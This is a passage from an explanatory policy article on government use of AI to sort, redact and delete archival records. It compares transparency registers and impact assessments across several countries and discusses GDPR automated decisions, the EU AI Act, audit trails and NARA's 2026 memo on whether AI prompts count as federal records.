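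The entry is still useful because it shows, for example, that a program makes an exact copy of the department's files on the supplier's system, and that the department deletes this copy after the analysis. In its data protection assessment, the department acknowledged a "lack of clarity" about whether the files included especially sensitive personal data, a legal category that covers health and ethnicity. It still concluded that the process was lawful and within the public's expectations. The summary gives no evidence of what the public expected.

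The department deleted its first 1.66 million files in July 2022, completed the assessment in June 2023 and published the entry in February 2024. The public therefore had no chance to question the tool until 19 months after the largest known deletion. The law requires an assessment before a project starts if the risk to people is likely to be high, but the department rated this risk as medium. It may also have made an earlier assessment that it did not mention.

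Under the guidance, departments should describe any tests for bias, including how well a model performs for different groups. The Cabinet Office mentions only that its scoring method gives less weight to very common words, which does not protect a subject that staff left off the list.

Someone who wants the full word list can ask for it under the Freedom of Information Act, but the department could claim an exemption. The requester would also first need to know that the tool existed, and making that known may be the register's main benefit.

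### Registers and assessments in other countries

US agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI. The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) inventory covers much more archival work than the British standard requires. Its web page lists 14 uses, of which four are in operation, six are being piloted and four are planned. One system in operation has generated tags and topics for about two million records shown to museum visitors. The pilots include software that writes catalogue descriptions and a search engine for presidential emails. NARA also plans to test AI on freedom of information requests.

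Another pilot compares a custom model on Amazon's platform with Google's service for finding and redacting personal data. In the tests described earlier, both companies' tools missed names from some groups more often than names from others, so the pilot's results for each group would be worth publishing. The table gives the name, purpose, status and technique of each use, but has no column for error rates or risk.

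The White House budget office sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and give people a way to appeal. Freedom of information work is not presumed to be high-impact, so each agency has to judge whether its redaction software qualifies. According to NARA's *AI Compliance Plan* (2025), the archive was still reviewing its own policies against the budget office's rules.

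An inventory's reliability also depends on the agency that compiles it. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency have not met even the Trump administration's minimal standards.

In Canada, departments complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, about a system's risks and safeguards. The answers place the system on one of four levels. A risk score of up to 25% of the maximum is Level I, and each higher level covers another 25 percentage points. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, the tool reduces the system's risk score by 15%. A system with a score of 28% would drop to 23.8% and move from Level II to Level I, where the requirements are lighter.

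Canadian departments must publish the results only for systems that help make administrative decisions, which affect someone's legal rights or interests. The duty probably covers software that helps refuse a request for a record, but probably not software that assigns subject terms.

New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, launched in 2020, is voluntary. Government agencies that sign it promise to explain their algorithms in plain English, include Māori perspectives, check for bias and give the public a contact for questions. An agency first rates how likely an algorithm is to cause unintended harm and how serious that harm would be, based partly on how many people it would affect. The commitments are essential only when the rating is high. A tool that misfiled the records of one small iwi could get a low rating because it would affect few people, even if the loss was serious for them.

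Australian agencies publish transparency statements. The National Archives of Australia says in its January 2026 statement, reproduced on the website APS AI Tracker, that it does not use AI "in any decision-making processes or public interaction". It does use AI to transcribe documents, extract their content and improve catalogue descriptions. As in the British guidance, these tasks don't count as decisions, although they affect which records a reader can find.

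The Australian government updated its AI policy in December 2025. Since then, according to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission*, the country's financial regulator has set up an internal register of AI uses and begun assessing their impact. It will report high-risk uses to the government's digital agency. These steps should improve supervision inside government, but the public gets no information from an internal register.

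These registers describe tools, not individual records. A reader who wants to know whether software indexed her grandfather's file needs a note in that file's catalogue entry, and none of the registers requires one.

### When sorting a record is a decision about a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions that software makes without human involvement if they have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. The law allows these decisions only in certain cases, and usually gives the person a right to have a human reconsider.

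If software files Mrs Okafor's 1931 letter under "Fisheries", Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. The GDPR protects only living people, and even if she were alive, the decision would be about her letter and none of her legal rights would depend on the subject term.

Decisions to keep or destroy records usually fall outside Article 22 for the same reason, but they can do serious harm. In 2010 the British Home Office destroyed thousands of landing cards that recorded the arrival of migrants from the Caribbean. Some migrants of that generation later had to prove how long they had lived in Britain, and lost jobs or homes when they couldn't. If an algorithm had chosen the cards, a court might well have treated their destruction as a decision about old files and blamed the harm on the later immigration decisions.

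Refusing a request is closer to a decision about a person. Suppose a woman who grew up in State care asks for her own file, and software removes half the pages without anyone checking. The software has limited her legal right to see her data, so Article 22 could apply.

A decision can still fall under the rule on automated decisions even if a person reviews it. In the SCHUFA case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to a sensitivity score that reviewers almost always follow.

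Britain relaxed its version of the rule in February 2026, when the relevant provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Public bodies can now make significant automated decisions more freely, but they must tell the person about the decision, let her contest it and provide human intervention if she asks. Stricter limits remain for especially sensitive data, which many government files contain. The Act treats a decision as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and approving 500 redactions with one click would probably not count.

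Other provisions, on archiving in the public interest, let an archive keep personal data for longer than their original purpose required, and refuse to erase them if erasure would seriously damage the archive's work. The archive must have safeguards, such as using no more personal data than necessary. British law also forbids using these provisions to make decisions about a particular person, except in approved medical research. An archive could therefore keep a patient's file for historians, but the provisions would not let a benefits office use that file to reassess her claim. They probably would not let a supplier train a commercial product on the file either, because the supplier's purpose is not archiving.

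### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. The areas it lists include policing, border control, employment and public benefits, but not archives or records management. Even in a listed area, a system that performs only a narrow procedural task is usually exempt, and the Act gives sorting incoming documents into categories as one example.

The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, which means using their data to assess things like their behaviour or health. Software that sorts a police force's incoming letters by topic would therefore probably be exempt, unless it also used them to rate people's risk of offending. Public authorities must list the high-risk systems they use in an EU database, but most software for classifying records will never appear there.

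The Act's introductory text also treats anonymising court judgments as an administrative task that should not count as high-risk. This seems optimistic, because even a small language model could restore some of the masked details in the human rights rulings described earlier.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for the listed areas from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. The postponement makes little difference to archives because the duties cover so few of their systems.

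### What an audit trail needs

Registers and legal categories describe a system in general. A court or historian who wants to know why software closed a particular file in 2026 needs an audit trail, the stored log of the system's decisions.

For deletions, the UK government's *AI Insights* suggests recording the date, the titles of the files or folders, and the reason. The reason will typically be that the software found no ongoing value, and if every entry says this, the log shows what the department deleted but not why the software selected those files. The guide separately recommends tracking versions of the model and the files, which would help if each log entry showed the version used.

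The American law firm Jones Walker has a fuller list for organisations that may have to reconstruct a decision. It includes the system and version, the information supplied, the output, the controls, the reviewer and the action that followed. For a decision about a record, a department would need to store:

- the record's reference number and a digital fingerprint of the text the software read (a short code that changes if anyone alters the text);
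- the model's name and version, with the prompt, word list or threshold in force that day;
- the category, score and any passage that the software marked;
- any explanation it gave at the time;
- who reviewed the result, what she could see on her screen and what she decided;
- the legal ground, the final action and the date;
- any later appeal or correction.

A newer program may transcribe the same scan differently. If the stored fingerprint does not match the new transcription, an investigator knows that the software read a different text. The note about the reviewer's screen shows whether she decided before seeing the suggestion.

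At two kilobytes an entry, a log of 1.5 million deletions would take up three gigabytes, so storage is not a serious obstacle. But the log needs its own retention schedule. If a department closes a record for 120 years and deletes the log after seven, nobody who eventually reads the record will be able to find out why it was closed.

### The US memo on AI records

American agencies may lawfully destroy many of these traces. NARA's memo *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains which ones they must keep. GovExec's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) dates the memo to 21 August 2026.

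Under the Federal Records Act, information is a record only if an agency made or received it in the course of public business and has preserved it, or should preserve it, as evidence of the agency's work or for the information it contains. The National Archives and Records Administration concludes that using AI doesn't automatically create a record. To decide whether material from an AI tool is a record, an agency should consider whether it relied on the material in a decision, used it for official business, circulated it or put it into an agency system.

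NARA gives two examples. In the first, an employee asks a chatbot questions for a white paper, then changes her topic and never uses the answers. Her questions and the answers are probably not records, even if the chatbot has saved them. In the second, an agency logs everything its staff do with AI, and its security team extracts one employee's log to investigate possible misuse. The extracted log becomes a record, but keeping a log inside the AI system is not enough to make it one.

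The memo excludes the commercial software itself from what counts as a record. An answer from ChatGPT can still be a record if an agency saves it and uses it for official business. GovExec described the exclusion more broadly, reporting that uses of Gemini and ChatGPT would probably not count as records.

Agencies can destroy non-records without NARA's approval, but need an approved schedule to destroy records. Two existing schedules let them destroy some records quickly. A transitory record is one that an agency needs for less than 180 days and has no legal or financial duty to keep, and the agency can destroy it once it is no longer needed. An intermediary record is one that staff use to create another record, and the agency can destroy it once the later record exists. The schedules are stricter than NARA's summary of them in the memo, because they exclude anything needed as evidence of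 decision-making.

The memo gives more protection to training data. NARA says that copies of agency records used to train AI are likely to count as records, and no general schedule covers data that an agency keeps only for training. An agency that trained a classifier on old sensitivity reviews therefore needs its own schedule before it can destroy that training data. Until then, an investigator could still check the labels for the source of a bias.

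### The argument over the memo

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, published in Just Security, that agencies effectively protect their decisions from oversight if they fail to create records of their interactions with AI. Marcum (2026) also objects that the public apparently had no opportunity to comment on the policy.

Suppose an official asks a chatbot which of five grants to cut, reads the answer and follows it without saving the conversation. She relied on the answer in a decision, which counts towards treating it as a record. But NARA's examples of likely records are prompts and outputs that an agency has saved in its own system, and NARA adds that an agency has not necessarily "received" material that stays on a company's platform. The official arguably ought to save the conversation, because the Act also covers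 material that an agency *should* preserve, but nobody is likely to find out if she doesn't.

The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), an article by the media lawyer Steve Zansberg, describes how reporters used Washington State's public records law to obtain city employees' conversations with ChatGPT. They reported alleged bid-rigging and found that a mayor's staff had copied half of an official letter from the chatbot. NARA's memo does not apply to cities, but federal prompts could be just as informative. The US housing department has refused to release some of its prompts, citing the deliberative process privilege.

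Zansberg argues that officials' prompts and the answers should generally be open to public records requests, but no court had published a decision on the question when Reason's *Are the Government’s Conversations with AI Accessible Under Public Records Laws* (2026) summarised his article in September. The memo covers only the duty to keep records, so a conversation it treats as a non-record might still be open to a freedom of information request while the agency holds it, though the agency may have deleted it before a request arrives.

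The best argument for the memo is the number of prompts officials could produce. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, reports that AI tools bought through the government's central deals had over 3.4 million users in May 2026. If each user typed ten prompts every working day, the government would produce about 8.5 billion prompts a year, most of them trivial. Keeping them all would create another backlog like the one that led departments to use classifiers, and many would contain personal data. The memo also treats AI consistently with older methods, since the law has never required officials to keep every rough note.

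Some agencies have gone further than NARA. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025) required the owners of its AI systems to keep all user interactions, including prompts and outputs, as official records. This requirement would be excessive when an employee asks a chatbot to shorten an email. NARA's approach suits that use, but it is too weak for software that helps decide what the public may read.

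### One suggested redaction

Suppose a requester asks a US agency for the 1975 memo about June Long. The agency's software suggests removing her Social Security number, her home address and the committee chairman's name. A reviewer accepts the first two suggestions, rejects the third and releases the memo. The table shows how NARA's guidance applies to the traces this process leaves.

| Trace | Likely status | Who might need it |
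|---|---|---|
| Prompt that found the memo | Record, if the agency saves it in the case file | A court deciding whether the search was adequate |
| The three suggestions and their scores | Record if saved and used, but the agency might call it intermediary | An auditor counting how often reviewers reject suggestions |
| The reviewer's decisions | Record | The requester, for an appeal |
| Routine log of the reviewer's actions | Non-record until the agency uses it | An investigator checking how long she spent on the page |
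| The supplier's standard software | Non-record | A historian trying to repeat the result |
| The agency's tests of the software | Record | Anyone estimating how many names it misses |
| Past reviews used for training | Record, with no general schedule | Anyone looking for the source of a bias |

Rejected suggestions are the easiest to lose, because the chairman's name appears in the released memo as if the software had never marked it. If the agency treats the suggestions as intermediary records and destroys them once the redacted copy exists, nobody can later count how often the software suggested redacting an official's name, or how often reviewers rejected the suggestion.

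An agency would be wrong to do this, because the suggestions are evidence of how the reviewer made her decision, and the schedule excludes such evidence. NARA could make this clear by adding the example to its guidance. NARA already suggests that agencies may need to keep search prompts in freedom of information case files, in case they have to defend a search in court, and the same argument applies to redactions.

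Even then, the evidence may not last, because the general schedule lets agencies destroy a freedom of information case file six years after their final action, or three years after a court's final ruling if that is later. June Long's address could stay hidden for decades. Agencies may keep case files longer if they need them, and it would make sense to keep this one as long as the redaction stands.
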